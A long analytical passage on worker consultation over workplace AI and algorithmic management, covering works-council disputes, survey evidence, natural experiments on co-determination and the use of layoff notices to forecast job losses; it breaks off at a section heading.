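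*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares the efforts of works councils at three German information and communications technology companies to influence which AI tools their employers adopted and how they used them. It sets out to explain when such efforts succeed. A wider study for the International Labour Organization, by Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025), in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, covers Deutsche Telekom and IBM in Germany as well as unions on other continents. It finds that talks achieve more under three conditions:

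- the employer cannot easily escape them, for instance by moving the work to a contractor
- law or collective agreements support workers' right to a say
- unions and councils also stand up for people outside the core workforce, such as contractors' staff

*AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026) describes how an employer can escape a council by moving analytics out of its reach. The call centre's 200 agents would be in a weak position if the company could send their calls to a contractor with no council.

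These conditions come from comparing cases, most of them chosen because workers had organised a response to AI, so companies where a council tried and failed may be missing. The studies can show how councils won certain terms, but not how often councils win them or whether the agents ended up with better jobs than agents elsewhere.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Bank told 45 call-centre staff that it no longer needed their jobs. It said a voice bot it had introduced to answer customers had cut calls by about 2,000 a week. Workers' representatives challenged this business case.

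The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the decision before the tribunal had ruled on the cuts. It apologised and admitted that it had not properly considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 people could keep their jobs, move to another role in the bank or leave.

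The dispute saved the jobs, but the bank did not promise to withdraw the bot. The agents knew how busy the phones were, and the managers had misjudged it. Freeman and Lazear's theory of works councils predicts that consultation helps firms by bringing out this kind of information, although here it came out through a public dispute after the decision. Earlier talks might have spared the bank an embarrassing reversal, but they might also have failed, since the managers seem to have trusted their own figures until the union contested them.

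Employers sometimes reverse such cuts without a union, but on worse terms for workers. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, cites the research firm Forrester as saying that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expects employers to reverse half of these layoffs quietly, by hiring offshore or at lower wages. The bank's staff, by contrast, could return to the jobs they already had, though the bank is a single case and Forrester's expectation is a forecast.

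### Delay, leverage and empty consultation

Employers complain that consultation slows them down. Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* warns French companies that it can delay an AI project by a month, or two if the council appoints an expert. In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who works with CMS, argues that the court in the MedIAGen case ordered a consultation on a mere suspicion of risk, even though 800 people had used the platform for months, long enough for the council to find real effects. He says a council should first identify a foreseeable risk, not rely on an expert to find one later.

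In the cases that reached court, refusing to consult took longer than consulting would have. CS Group's council asked for a consultation on 17 September 2025. A consultation with an expert would have ended by 17 November if the documents had been ready on the day of the request. Instead, the company paused its rollout, went to a hearing in December and lost on 29 January, more than four months after the request, and it still had to consult. Because its old licence expired on 7 November, the company would have faced a gap of about ten days even if it had agreed at once, so it should have gone to the council earlier.

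Councils do use lawsuits as leverage. Infopro's councils sued after the company refused to negotiate its whole approach to AI. But they gained little by suing, and judges have reduced or refused many of the councils' demands. The Nanterre court set the daily penalty at a fiftieth of what the first council had asked for. The Paris court refused to order France Télévisions to hand over a long list of documents before the consultation began, and the emergency judge in the CS Group case declined to enforce the appointment of an expert, which requires a different procedure. These cases may still understate the councils' leverage, because there is no ruling when an employer gives way to a threat to sue.

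The councils reply that consultation after a rollout is a mere formality, and French case law largely supports them. An employer must consult before it makes a decision firm enough to affect how it runs the business, even if the details are still open, because later talks about details cannot undo the decision. The judge in the MedIAGen case ordered a suspension so that the council's opinion could still influence the final decision.

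Loiseau accepts part of this. He notes that a software rollout, unlike an office move, can be stopped halfway, so a late consultation can still be useful. He would weigh that against the cost of stopping, and would suspend a tool only if the employer could still change how it used the tool. That is a reasonable test, but Infopro's councils say their employer could have changed its plans and chose not to. French law gave them a hearing and a pause, after which the company could go ahead. A German council with a veto over the same tools could have refused to approve them until it got the charter, provided the tools allowed the employer to monitor staff.

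Some French companies reduce the risk of these disputes by telling the works council about AI tests before they begin. CMS notes that recent collective agreements commit employers to do this, and that a council that already knows about a trial is less likely to demand a formal consultation while it is running.

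## Surveys of managers, workers and works councils

The works councils in these cases were unusual because they had either sued their employers or negotiated terms good enough to interest researchers. Surveys also reach councils that did neither. The most detailed survey on AI comes from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which studies digital technology.

### What German works councils report

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, report on telephone interviews with 385 German firms in 2024 and 440 in 2025, all of which had works councils. Interviewers spoke to the manager best placed to answer questions about AI and, where they could, to a council member, usually the chair. They reached 224 council members in the first round and 233 in the second. About half the firms had between 50 and 249 employees, and the rest were larger. The firms were in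 manufacturing, energy and services where AI seemed likely to be useful, such as retail, telecoms and finance. Because 160 firms took part in both rounds, the researchers could check whether a change between the years was real or came from having different firms in the sample.

Half of the firms had at least one AI application in regular operation in 2024, and 62% did in 2025. Firms used AI mostly in IT, administration, and sales and marketing. A quarter used or were testing it in human resources, for example to answer employees' questions (15% of firms) or to screen job applications (11%). The questions about councils' involvement were about new technology in general, and most of the councils had probably never dealt with anything like the call-scoring software.

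In 2025, 53% of German works councils said that managers involved them when introducing new technology, and 44% said they had a part in overseeing its use. Only 35% said they had a say during planning. None of these shares had changed significantly since 2024. German law requires talks at the planning stage, so the 35% figure should be close to 100%. Not all of the other 65% are breaches of the law, because council members decided for themselves what counted as involvement. A member who had received only a short briefing might have said no. Still, many German councils seem to be brought in only after the decision has been made, as when a call-centre council first sees the software after managers have signed with the vendor.

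Councils knew more about AI in the second round than in the first, although they started from a low level.

| Works councils' answers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had enough information to understand the firm's AI | 25% | 37% |
| Had enough opportunities for training | 42% | 57% |
| Had taken no steps to build expertise in AI | 70% | 51% |
| Disagreed with managers about what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |
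| Had used the right to an expert paid by the employer | 16% | 17% |
| Firms with a specific agreement on AI | 4 | 31 |

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack attribute the better information and training to the public debate about AI and perhaps to the EU's AI Act, which requires firms to train employees who work with AI.

German works councils hardly increased their use of paid experts, even though the 2021 reform was meant to make experts easier to get. One obstacle may be the increasingly common disputes over what counts as AI. The reform applies only to AI, so an employer may avoid paying for an expert by calling its software ordinary analytics. As with New York City's law on hiring software, the employer first decides whether the rule applies, but a German works council can contest that decision in court.

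Among the firms that took part twice, the number with a specific AI agreement rose from 2 to 12, and the number with rules on IT systems in general rose from 17 to 23. In the full sample, 31 firms had an AI agreement, about 13% of those where a council member gave an interview. These counts don't measure how good the agreements are. An agreement that forbids staff to paste customer data into a chatbot counts the same as one that stops the employer from dismissing people because of their scores.

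### Two worlds of co-determination

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack divide the councils into two groups of roughly equal size. In the cooperative group, managers involve the council regularly and on matters of substance. Councils in the other group reported no part in planning, introducing or overseeing technology. The researchers call this group "conflict-ridden" because its councils must repeatedly fight for rights they already have by law. Managers and councils typically argue about outside experts, performance monitoring, data handling and how long a pilot may last. Pilot length was also at issue in the French cases about when a test becomes a launch.

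Cooperative firms and the others both appear in every industry in the survey, although cooperative firms are somewhat more common among large companies. Works councils have the same legal rights in both groups, so the law can't explain why some are consulted and others are not. Managers' attitudes and the council's skill probably matter more. The law may still increase the number of firms that consult, since some of the cooperative firms might not consult anyone if they had no council.

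According to the councils, 49% of firms involved employees in introducing new technology and 32% in planning it. In the 2024 interviews, firms that involved the council also tended to involve employees, and employees in these firms accepted AI more readily.

This link is the survey's main evidence that consultation helps AI projects succeed. The evidence is weaker because the researchers did not interview employees and relied on managers and council members to estimate their acceptance. Acceptance also rose between the two rounds without any clear change in involvement. The share of managers who rated it as high rose from 15% to 25%, and the share of council members from 28% to 40%. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that employees had grown used to chatbots in their private lives. Acceptance was also higher in firms with more graduates, and in IT and finance than in manufacturing and retail.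 Consultation may have contributed too, but software engineers would probably accept AI more readily than warehouse workers even if neither group had been consulted.

### Where managers and councils disagree

Council members rated acceptance higher than managers did in both years, which is odd because one might expect workers' representatives to be more sceptical. Perhaps employees tell their council what they like about a tool, while managers notice how few people use it. Councils on good terms with management may also have been more likely to give interviews.

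On other questions, council members were more worried than managers. About 76% of managers thought that AI raised productivity, compared with 62% of council members. Council members were slightly more likely than managers to expect AI to intensify work, make each person's performance more visible and leave employees less freedom to make their own decisions, but most people in both groups expected little change in any of these.

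Managers and councils gave very similar answers about jobs. A clear majority of each expected no effect, and about a third expected a slight fall. But Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that managers and council members in the same firm often disagreed. Suppose that, in 100 firms, 30 managers and 30 council members expect AI to cut jobs. If both expect cuts in only 10 of the firms, then only the manager expects them in 20 firms, and only the council member does in another 20. Early disclosure would warn the councils in the first 20 firms and give those in the second 20 some reassurance.

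The researchers asked only managers what their firms did with the time AI saved. Among firms that reported productivity gains in 2025, 82% used the time to improve products and reduce errors, 70% to cut overtime, 47% to make work less intense and 40% to reduce staff. Firms could give more than one answer. Works councils might have given a lower figure for less intense work, since more councils than managers expected AI to make work harder.

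International surveys also find that employers and employees expect AI to affect jobs differently, but the surveys differ on which side is more pessimistic. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* (December 2026) reports that most employers expect no cuts from AI in the near future, while many workers worry about losing their jobs.

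Both results can be true. If 95 firms out of 100 expect no change and the other five expect to cut 14% of their jobs, the average expected change is a 0.7% fall. Employees can also expect their firm to grow and still fear for their own jobs. A call centre that has budgeted for a 40% cut would be one of the few firms that pull the average down, and its agents could not tell from the average which kind of firm they work for.

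### What managers in six countries report

In Germany, researchers could compare the works council's answers with the manager's. Most employer surveys don't allow this check. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers for the OECD, at firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Interviewers telephoned the managers between June and August 2024. The survey covered the type of software that the call centre plans to buy, including tools that monitor the content or tone of calls.

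The managers said whether their firms had any of six safeguards:

- guidelines on how to introduce or use the tools
- consultation of workers or their representatives
- impact or risk assessments
- regular audits of the software
- an ethics officer or ethics board
- a channel for complaints or whistle-blowers

Nearly 90% of firms had at least one governance measure, according to the OECD. Guidelines were the most common, and the share of firms with them ranged from 46% to 91% across the six countries. Almost two-thirds of firms said they consulted workers.

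Much of this consultation left out the workers whom the software manages. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, from TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reports that firms mainly consulted managers. In the call centre, that would mean asking the supervisors who will read the scores but not the agents who will be scored. A manager could also have counted a feedback form sent round after the launch as consultation, though French and German law require far more.

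The OECD also asked managers who used the tools whether they had noticed any of five problems, including workers not knowing about the software. Fewer managers reported this than reported unclear responsibility for wrong decisions (28%), decisions whose logic was hard to follow (27%) or poor protection of workers' health (27%). Managers can report this problem only if they know what their workers know, so the true figure may be higher.

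Nearly two-thirds of these managers reported at least one problem. If nearly 90% of the same managers also had a safeguard, more than half must have had both. This does not prove that the safeguards failed, because firms may adopt them after problems arise. The United States had both the widest use of the tools and the largest share of managers with concerns. The OECD says more research is needed to learn which safeguards work. *Governing algorithmic management tools* (2026), a session at its March conference, still treated their effectiveness as an open question.

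### What workers report

The best-known evidence linking consultation to better outcomes for workers comes from surveys that the OECD ran in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to the OECD's *Using AI in the workplace* (2024), they covered 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Finance firms mostly used AI to analyse data and detect fraud, and manufacturers used it in production and maintenance. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, which presents the main results, reports that workers had better outcomes where employers offered training and where they consulted workers.

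The OECD repeated the surveys in 2026, covering more than 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers in 13 countries and a wider range of industries. According to its December brief on jobs, few firms said AI had played a major role in staff cuts, but the risk seemed larger for low-skilled workers, people early in their careers and employees of large firms. The new survey's answers on consultation could show whether the 2022 link also holds for chatbots and AI assistants, which many more workers now use.

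Nordic surveys are closer to the call centre's case because they ask workers about algorithmic management. In a Finnish survey described by FEPS, a centre-left think tank in Brussels, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with their employer's communication or felt that they could influence decisions about algorithms, a poor result for a country with strong unions. In a Norwegian survey, algorithmic management was associated with heavier workloads, less autonomy, lower trust and more stress, but the harm depended heavily on workplace conditions. TUAC cites Nordic evidence that the harm was smaller where workers had real influence over company decisions and took part in introducing the tools.

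Eurofound's October 2026 study helps identify the workers who might gain most from having a say. It looks at job strain, which occurs when a job's demands exceed the resources it offers, such as autonomy and support. Employees whose performance or working hours were controlled by a program generally reported more strain than others. The link was weakest for programs that only allocate tasks. Monitoring also seemed to make strained jobs slightly worse. Monitored employees in strained jobs reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement than Eurofound would have expected from adding the effects of strain and monitoring together. The call-centre agents could easily face both, because the software would leave them the harder calls and then score how they handled them.

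Eurofound recommends that employers be open about what they monitor and that governments make existing rights to information and consultation work in practice. The case for these measures rests on the harm associated with monitoring. The study compares employees who work under monitoring programs with employees who do not, so it cannot show whether consultation reduces the harm.

Worker surveys are also limited because many workers don't know what software their employer uses. Holubová (2022) surveyed 1,395 workers for *Algorithmic Management*. A third knew that their workplace used algorithmic management tools, a third believed that it did not, and the rest didn't know.

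Surveys that rely on workers' own answers can understate any harm from software that manages them if some don't know it is being used on them. Suppose that software scores 50 of 100 agents, that only 25 of those 50 know it, and that stress affects 60% of the scored agents and 40% of the others. The survey would count the 25 unaware agents as unscored, which would raise that group's stress rate to 47% and reduce the measured gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 13.

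### Why consultation may not deserve the credit

Well-run firms may consult their workers and also treat them well in other ways. In an invented example, 50 of 100 firms are well run. Staff accept AI readily in 60% of the well-run firms and 20% of the badly run ones, whether or not the firm consults them.

| | Firms that consult | Firms that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Well run | 40, with ready acceptance in 24 | 10, with ready acceptance in 6 |
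| Badly run | 10, with ready acceptance in 2 | 40, with ready acceptance in 8 |
| Share with ready acceptance | 52% | 28% |

A survey of these firms would show a 24-point gap in favour of consultation, even though consultation has no effect in the example. Researchers can reduce the error by comparing firms of the same size and industry, but it is harder to compare firms that are equally well managed, because good management is hard to measure.

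The choice of software could also produce the link between consultation and satisfaction. A firm that wants to buy a translation tool has little reason to expect objections from its works council and may consult it freely. A firm that wants software to score its staff may put off consulting it for as long as possible. Employees in the first firm would then be happier with their AI mainly because of what it does, rather than because they were consulted.

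Managers have a reason to describe their own firms favorably, and mid-level managers may not know what head office discussed with the workforce. According to TUAC, 63% of firms claim to consult workers, while only 35% of German works councils said that managers involved them in planning. The countries and questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast is a reason to prefer surveys that interview both sides.

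Every firm in the German survey had a works council, so it can't show whether AI projects go better in firms with councils than in firms without them. The survey also left out business support services, the industry in which official statistics place independent call centres, so even a call centre with 200 agents and a council would not have been in the sample. A bank's own call centre could have been included as part of the bank.

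Council members also gave interviews at only 233 of the 440 firms in 2025. If the other councils were less involved in planning, the 35% figure is too high. For example, if managers had involved only 20% of those councils, the share across all 440 firms would be 28%.

The 160 firms that took part twice could eventually provide better evidence. Researchers could check whether acceptance rises in firms that start to involve their works council. Management quality changes slowly, so it would largely not affect this comparison. Few firms may have changed how they involve their council between 2024 and 2025, since overall involvement stayed about the same, but further rounds would add more. A firm that starts consulting may still be changing other things at the same time. If it has just replaced its chief executive, for instance, the survey could not separate the effect of consultation from that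 of the new chief executive.

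## Laboratory and natural experiments on worker consultation

Consultation often comes with good management. Unlike surveys, experiments can separate the effects of the two, as long as the firm's own managers don't decide whether to consult. The OECD has run a very small laboratory experiment of this kind with algorithmic management software. Economists have also studied laws that gave a formal voice to workers in some firms but not in similar ones.

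### A simulated system in three German firms

Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, describes an OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which the experimenters altered to change both the firm's productivity and the quality of the jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives consulted one another and agreed on a design that, in their judgment, kept the firm's productivity gains and made the jobs better.

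A simulation lets workers try a system during early consultation, when otherwise nobody would have used it. The call centre's agents could spend one morning with software that scores each call as it ends and another with software that gives them a weekly summary. They could then tell managers which they preferred while the company could still choose between vendors.

The productivity result is weaker than it sounds because it rests on the participants' judgement. Aloisi and De Stefano make the stronger claim that consultation preserved the productivity gains. The participants may well be right, since managers had little reason to accept a design they expected to reduce output. But people who have just negotiated a compromise tend to think well of it, and small losses are hard to see. If the weekly summary made agents 3% less productive, an agent who takes 40 calls a shift would take about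 one fewer, a difference that would be hard to notice in a morning.

Measuring such a loss takes many people. If agents' output typically differs from the average by 15%, researchers would need about 390 agents in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3% difference. Each group would be nearly twice the size of the call centre's entire staff. Researchers would need far fewer agents if each one tried both versions.

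Three firms are also too few to show how often such talks succeed. German managers usually need the works council's agreement before they can monitor staff with software, so they have a strong reason to reach one. In a Californian call centre without a union, managers could end the talks whenever they liked. Milanez wants to repeat the experiment with more participants and in other industries and countries. It would help to record which design managers would have chosen alone, because the effect of consultation is the difference between that design and the one chosen after the talks.

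### Workers on German company boards

Most of the evidence on formal worker voice in real firms concerns seats for workers on company boards. Economists call this co-determination too, although workers usually hold a minority of the board's votes and can't block decisions.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) uses a 1994 German reform as a natural experiment. Until then, workers in every stock corporation elected a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives and takes part in major decisions. The reform removed this requirement for corporations founded after 10 August 1994 with fewer than 500 employees, but older corporations had to keep the worker seats.

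The economists compared corporations founded shortly before that date with those founded shortly after it. As a check, they made the same comparison for limited liability companies, whose rules did not change. If younger firms paid less just because they were younger, the gap would appear in both kinds of company.

Board seats for workers had almost no effect on pay. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a wage gain of more than about 4%, or €120 a month for someone who earns €3,000. American unions typically raise wages by 10% to 20%. The seats also did not change wage differences within firms or the share of revenue that went to workers.

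Opponents of worker directors had worried more about investment than about wages. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, recall that the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979 that workers would turn a firm's assets into pay and perks for themselves until investors stopped supplying capital. But German corporations with worker directors used, if anything, more capital than those without. The US National Bureau of Economic Research, summarising the research, reported that their long-term capital stocks were 40% to 50% higher, whereas Jäger and Schoefer now describe their capital intensity as only slightly higher. The size of the difference is therefore uncertain, but neither account suggests that investors withdrew.

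A worker on the board of the call centre's owner might learn of the plan to cut 80 jobs before managers signed a contract. But the worker could not outvote the shareholders' representatives, and the German results give no reason to expect that having a worker on the board would raise the agents' pay.

### Finland's right to a voice

A Finnish law of 1991 is closer to consultation. It gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in management and let the two sides negotiate the form. In most firms they chose an advisory committee. If they could not agree, workers could claim 20% of the seats on either the board or another management body, whichever the firm chose. Their representatives had no say over wages, strikes, or the appointment and pay of managers. Representatives interviewed for *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) saw their task as improving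 communication and cooperation, and did not believe they could decide anything.

Harju and his co-authors compared firms that were above the 150-employee threshold before the reform with firms that were below it. The two groups had followed parallel trends until 1991, so the economists attribute later differences to the law. Firms could shrink below the threshold or grow past it afterwards, which blurs the comparison. The right-hand column of the table gives estimates that correct for this.

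| Outcome | Simple comparison | Corrected for changes in firm size |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 7% higher | 14% higher |
| Average wages of comparable workers | 2.4% higher | 6.5% higher |
| Share of workers who lost their job and had no other | 2 percentage points lower | Up to 6 points lower |

The simple estimate of the productivity gain is 7%, which is statistically significant but imprecise, as it is compatible with a true effect of 1% to 14%. The wage gain is borderline significant and went mainly to lower-paid workers. Profit margins did not change.

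The true productivity effect may lie towards the bottom of that range. A 1992 survey found that 81% of firms with 150 to 199 employees had set up representation or were planning to, but some would have done so without the law. Harju and colleagues calculate that the law brought representation to only about half of the firms just above the threshold. If the whole 7% came from that half, output per worker in those firms rose by about 14%, a large effect for an advisory committee.

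The law affected whether workers kept their jobs more than how they felt about them. Workers quit for other jobs about as often as before and took as much sick leave. Their answers to a national survey on the quality of working life improved slightly.

The fall in job losses matters most for the call centre, whose 200 agents would have put it above the threshold. The fall was two percentage points, or 14% of the normal rate, so a firm of that size would have had about four fewer people a year leave for unemployment. Representatives told the researchers that avoiding layoffs was one of their main aims. They could not veto layoffs, so they must have relied on information and persuasion. A committee that learns early that orders are falling can propose shorter hours or a hiring freeze instead of layoffs, and its members can convince colleagues that the trouble is real, much as Freeman and Lazear's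 theory predicts.

However, Finland was in a severe recession at the time, and this kind of persuasion may work best in one. Orders come back after a recession, so a firm has a reason to keep people it will need again. If the call centre's software works, staff won't get the simple calls back. A committee could still argue for retraining, or for cutting the 80 jobs only as people leave, but not for waiting until business improves.

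In 2008, Finland extended shop-floor representation, another right to information and consultation, to smaller firms, creating a second natural experiment. Harju and colleagues found that the change had only limited effects, and they note that Finnish shop-floor representatives are much weaker than German works councils.

Researchers in India and China have run field experiments inside firms, mostly in manufacturing. The experiments consulted workers directly, through methods such as anonymous surveys and meetings in which workers took part, rather than through elected representatives. Workers became more satisfied and quit less often, unlike in Finland. Harju and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because most Finnish firms already had shop-floor representatives before 1991, so the new committee added less than a first anonymous survey might add in a garment factory.

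### Why the effects are small

*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviews research from several countries and finds mostly zero or slightly positive effects. It also estimates the economy-wide effects of ten major reforms among 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019, comparing each reforming country with a weighted average of countries that had not changed their laws and had developed similarly beforehand. Wages, productivity and GDP grew no faster or slower after the reforms than in the comparison countries. These estimates have wide margins of error, so there could still be a modest effect in either direction.

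Their main explanation is that the laws give workers little power. Shareholders can nearly always outvote the workers on a board. Many European managers also listen to their staff informally, so a formal right changes less than it appears to. The countries with these laws also tend to have strong unions and industry-wide wage agreements, which may already have solved the problems that a board seat would address.

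These explanations lead to different predictions for American workers. If informal consultation limits the effect in Europe, a new right could matter more in a country where managers consult less. But a worker representative in Finland could also rely on a union and a collective agreement, and an American representative without either might achieve less with the same right. Jäger and Schoefer warn against applying the estimates to the United States. They do note that research on French companies, which had to add workers to their boards from 2015, found similar results even though French industrial relations are more hostile.

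If these rights are expensive for employers, firms should cluster just below the size at which the rights begin to apply. Finnish firms did not cluster below 150 employees, and German founders did not delay incorporation to avoid worker seats on their boards. French firms do cluster below a threshold at which works councils and many other duties begin, but the economists who studied them attribute this mainly to the rules on dismissals. The Finnish result is weaker evidence of low costs because workers had to claim the right, so a firm whose staff seemed unlikely to claim it had no reason to stay below the threshold.

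### Does consultation slow new technology?

Employers could still object that consultation delays new technology. The OECD expects consultation to help adoption, because managers without algorithmic tools often cite staff resistance as a reason for not using them.

Data from German workplaces in 2016 partly support the employers. Only 9% of workplaces that could elect a works council had one, and those were mostly large. Large workplaces also buy more technology, so a raw comparison would overstate how much technology workplaces have when they have a council. Researchers therefore gave more weight to the workplaces without a council that most resembled those with one. After this adjustment, workplaces with a council had less digital technology than those without. But where many people did physically demanding work, workplaces with a council had more.

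That pattern fits the interests of the workers the councils represent. A robot that lifts crates reduces the strain on workers' backs, while software that logs each movement mainly helps supervisors. German councils can veto such software.

*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) finds the opposite link across Europe. Among more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 countries, those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and other advanced digital tools, including software that analyses data with AI. Belloc and colleagues conclude that representation probably does not discourage adoption and may lead firms to organise work so that people and machines complement each other. An earlier version, *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice*, also links representation to more training and more changes in how firms produce things, with no sign of job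 losses.

Both findings can be true, because representatives in most European countries have weaker rights than German councils and so have fewer ways to stop a purchase. But both datasets cover firms at a single point in time, so neither can show what caused what. German workers sometimes elect a council because they have heard that a restructuring is coming, which would make it look as if the council had brought the new technology. Profitable firms may also tolerate representatives more easily and have more money for robots.

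Neither comparison measured delay. In both, a firm counts as an adopter whether it installs a system in April or June. Whether the wait is worth it depends on how long it lasts and how much the talks improve the system. Suppose the call centre has a three-year software contract that ends on a fixed date. The following shares are simple arithmetic and ignore the cost of the talks.

| Delay | Months of use left | Improvement needed to break even |
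|---|---|---|
| One month, as in France without an expert | 35 | 3% |
| Two months, as in France with an expert | 34 | 6% |
| Six months, as in a long German dispute | 30 | 20% |

A works council could plausibly find a 6% improvement, for example by pointing out that the software sends angry callers in circles before connecting them to an agent. A 20% improvement is much harder to find. But the company would count only its own gain, and a fairer score benefits the agents even if it adds nothing to profits.

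The reply that consultation produces better-designed systems rests mainly on the OECD experiment and on correlations like these. Case studies are less encouraging. Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2025), in *Between control and participation*, studied algorithmic management in German logistics. The managers had not set out to build a surveillance system, but the software still moved knowledge from the workers to the centre and reduced the workers' power. A council that asks only whether managers plan to spy on workers could miss this kind of harm.

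Representatives can also change how a monitoring system works once it is running. If an agreement bars managers from disciplining agents over individual scores, the agents have less reason to resent the software, but also less reason to fear a low score. That fear may be part of how the software raises productivity. If productivity fell because agents were less afraid, that would not mean the talks had produced a badly designed system, since the company's loss would be matched by a gain to the agents.

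### Telling workers about the software

None of these studies isolates the effect of disclosure. A company could tell agents exactly how it scores them without asking their opinion, which is roughly what the weaker laws require. Two experiments come closer to testing the effect of that information.

In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling tested how people respond when an algorithm rather than a person decides how closely to control their work. Participants did a real task online under low, medium or high control. They worked harder when a human had chosen to control them, even under high control, but not when an algorithm had.

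An employer that truthfully tells its staff that software controls them may therefore lose some of the effect it wanted. But the participants were strangers doing a short task, whereas a call-centre agent knows that a supervisor will read the scores and that their bonus depends on them.

A field experiment at an Asian financial technology company tested disclosure more directly, among staff who phoned customers about overdue loans. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback*, varied whether software or a manager wrote each employee's performance feedback, and separately varied which one the employee was told had written it. Employees performed about 13% better with feedback from the software than with feedback from managers. Those who believed their feedback came from software performed about 5% worse than those who believed it came from a manager.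 This loss was smaller among longer-serving employees.

On those figures, a company that uses such software and tells its employees still gains, but it would gain more by not telling them. This gives employers a reason not to disclose voluntarily, and so strengthens the case for requiring them to. It also means that disclosure lowers output, at least at first. Employees might react less badly if they had time to learn that the feedback is useful, or if a council had checked it and vouched for it. The experiment tested neither possibility.

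Its design also differs from a notice law in that some employees were deceived about who had assessed them. A law would replace silence, which leaves people to guess, with honest notice. Call-centre agents who suspect that software listens to every call may already distrust their scores, and if so, honest notice would change little.

More detailed disclosure might have different effects. If the call centre published its criteria, agents could see that reading out the refund policy earns points, and could challenge their scores when the software fails to register that they read it. They could also read out the policy to callers who never asked for a refund. A company that expects this will want to publish vague criteria, which would not help an agent challenge a wrong score. Experiments that compare a one-line notice with a full list of criteria could show whether detailed disclosure does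 more to help agents correct their scores or to encourage them to game the criteria.

### From standing rights to one deployment

The Finnish and German laws gave workers a permanent role in running firms, whereas the duties in dispute over AI usually begin with one event, such as the purchase of call-scoring software, and this difference probably matters a good deal.

Representatives with a permanent seat see the budget every year and learn which of the managers' forecasts to trust. Managers who expect to meet them again next month have a reason not to mislead them. If the call centre instead had to find three agents to consult in February about software due in April, those agents would be trying to assess the vendor's claims while reading their first business case.

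The French rules combine the two, since employers must consult an existing committee on new technology. The Finnish results therefore apply more to France than to the bare notice that the AI Act will require. They are also averages over everything the representatives discussed, from factory closures to opening hours. Talks about a single system could have a much larger or smaller effect than the average, and most firms in the Finnish sample were not introducing anything like call-scoring software.

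A standing right is also harder for employers to avoid. The French employers who called their launches pilots argued that their duty to consult had not yet begun. A worker who already sits on the management group can ask about a launch at the next meeting, whatever the managers call it.

A large company could test the triggered duty directly. It might introduce scoring software at 60 call centres and choose 30 by lot, where staff would hear the scoring criteria and discuss them two months before the launch. Staff at the other 30 would get only the notice the law requires. Comparing resignations, sick leave, scoring errors and calls answered over the next year would measure what the talks added. The same test with ten teams at one site would be much weaker, because a single difficult supervisor could skew the results and agents on different teams would talk to one another.

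The EU's Platform Work Directive may provide a natural experiment sooner. Most member countries missed the deadline to put it into national law, so delivery riders in some countries will have a right to know how an app ranks them months or years before riders for the same company elsewhere. Researchers could track riders' pay, hours and account suspensions on both sides of a border. Governments that act early may already protect riders better, so researchers would have to account for that difference and would also need the platforms' own records, which few outsiders have seen.

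## Layoff notices as an early warning of job losses from AI

Employers send layoff notices to a state office as well as to workers, and many states publish them. Outsiders, such as a college deciding which courses to offer, could use them to anticipate job losses. The notices predict job losses fairly well, but so far they contain almost no information about AI. To warn of its effects, they would have to show why jobs are being cut as well as how many.

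### From state filings to a national indicator

In *Advance layoff notices and aggregate job loss* (2024), Krolikowski and Lunsford, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, built a national indicator from WARN notices. They collected almost 75,000 notices from 33 states, covering more than 8 million workers. Their 2022 working paper of the same title gives the details.

They couldn't simply add up the states' figures. Michigan's records start in 1990 and California's in 2006, so a national total would jump whenever a state joined. It would also drop whenever a state published late. They dealt with this in four steps:

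1. They added up the workers in each state's notices for each month, left out revised notices to avoid counting anyone twice, and removed seasonal patterns.
2. They took the logarithm of each figure, subtracted the state's average and divided by its standard deviation. The result, *z*, measures how unusual the month was for that state. This puts California, where notices cover about 5,000 workers in a typical month, on the same scale as Iowa, where they cover about 170.
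3. They assumed that *z* = *λf* + *e*. Here *f* is a national factor that all states share, *λ* is how strongly a state responds to it, and *e* is whatever is peculiar to that state and month. The factor also depends partly on its own value a month earlier.
4. They used an algorithm to find the values of *f* and *λ* that best fit the data from 28 states, including months in which some states had no figures.

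On 1 January 2003, for example, United Airlines filed notices for almost 20,000 workers around Chicago. The model should treat most of the resulting jump in notices as specific to Illinois, because other states did not have one. A simple total would have suggested a national crisis.

### What the indicator predicts

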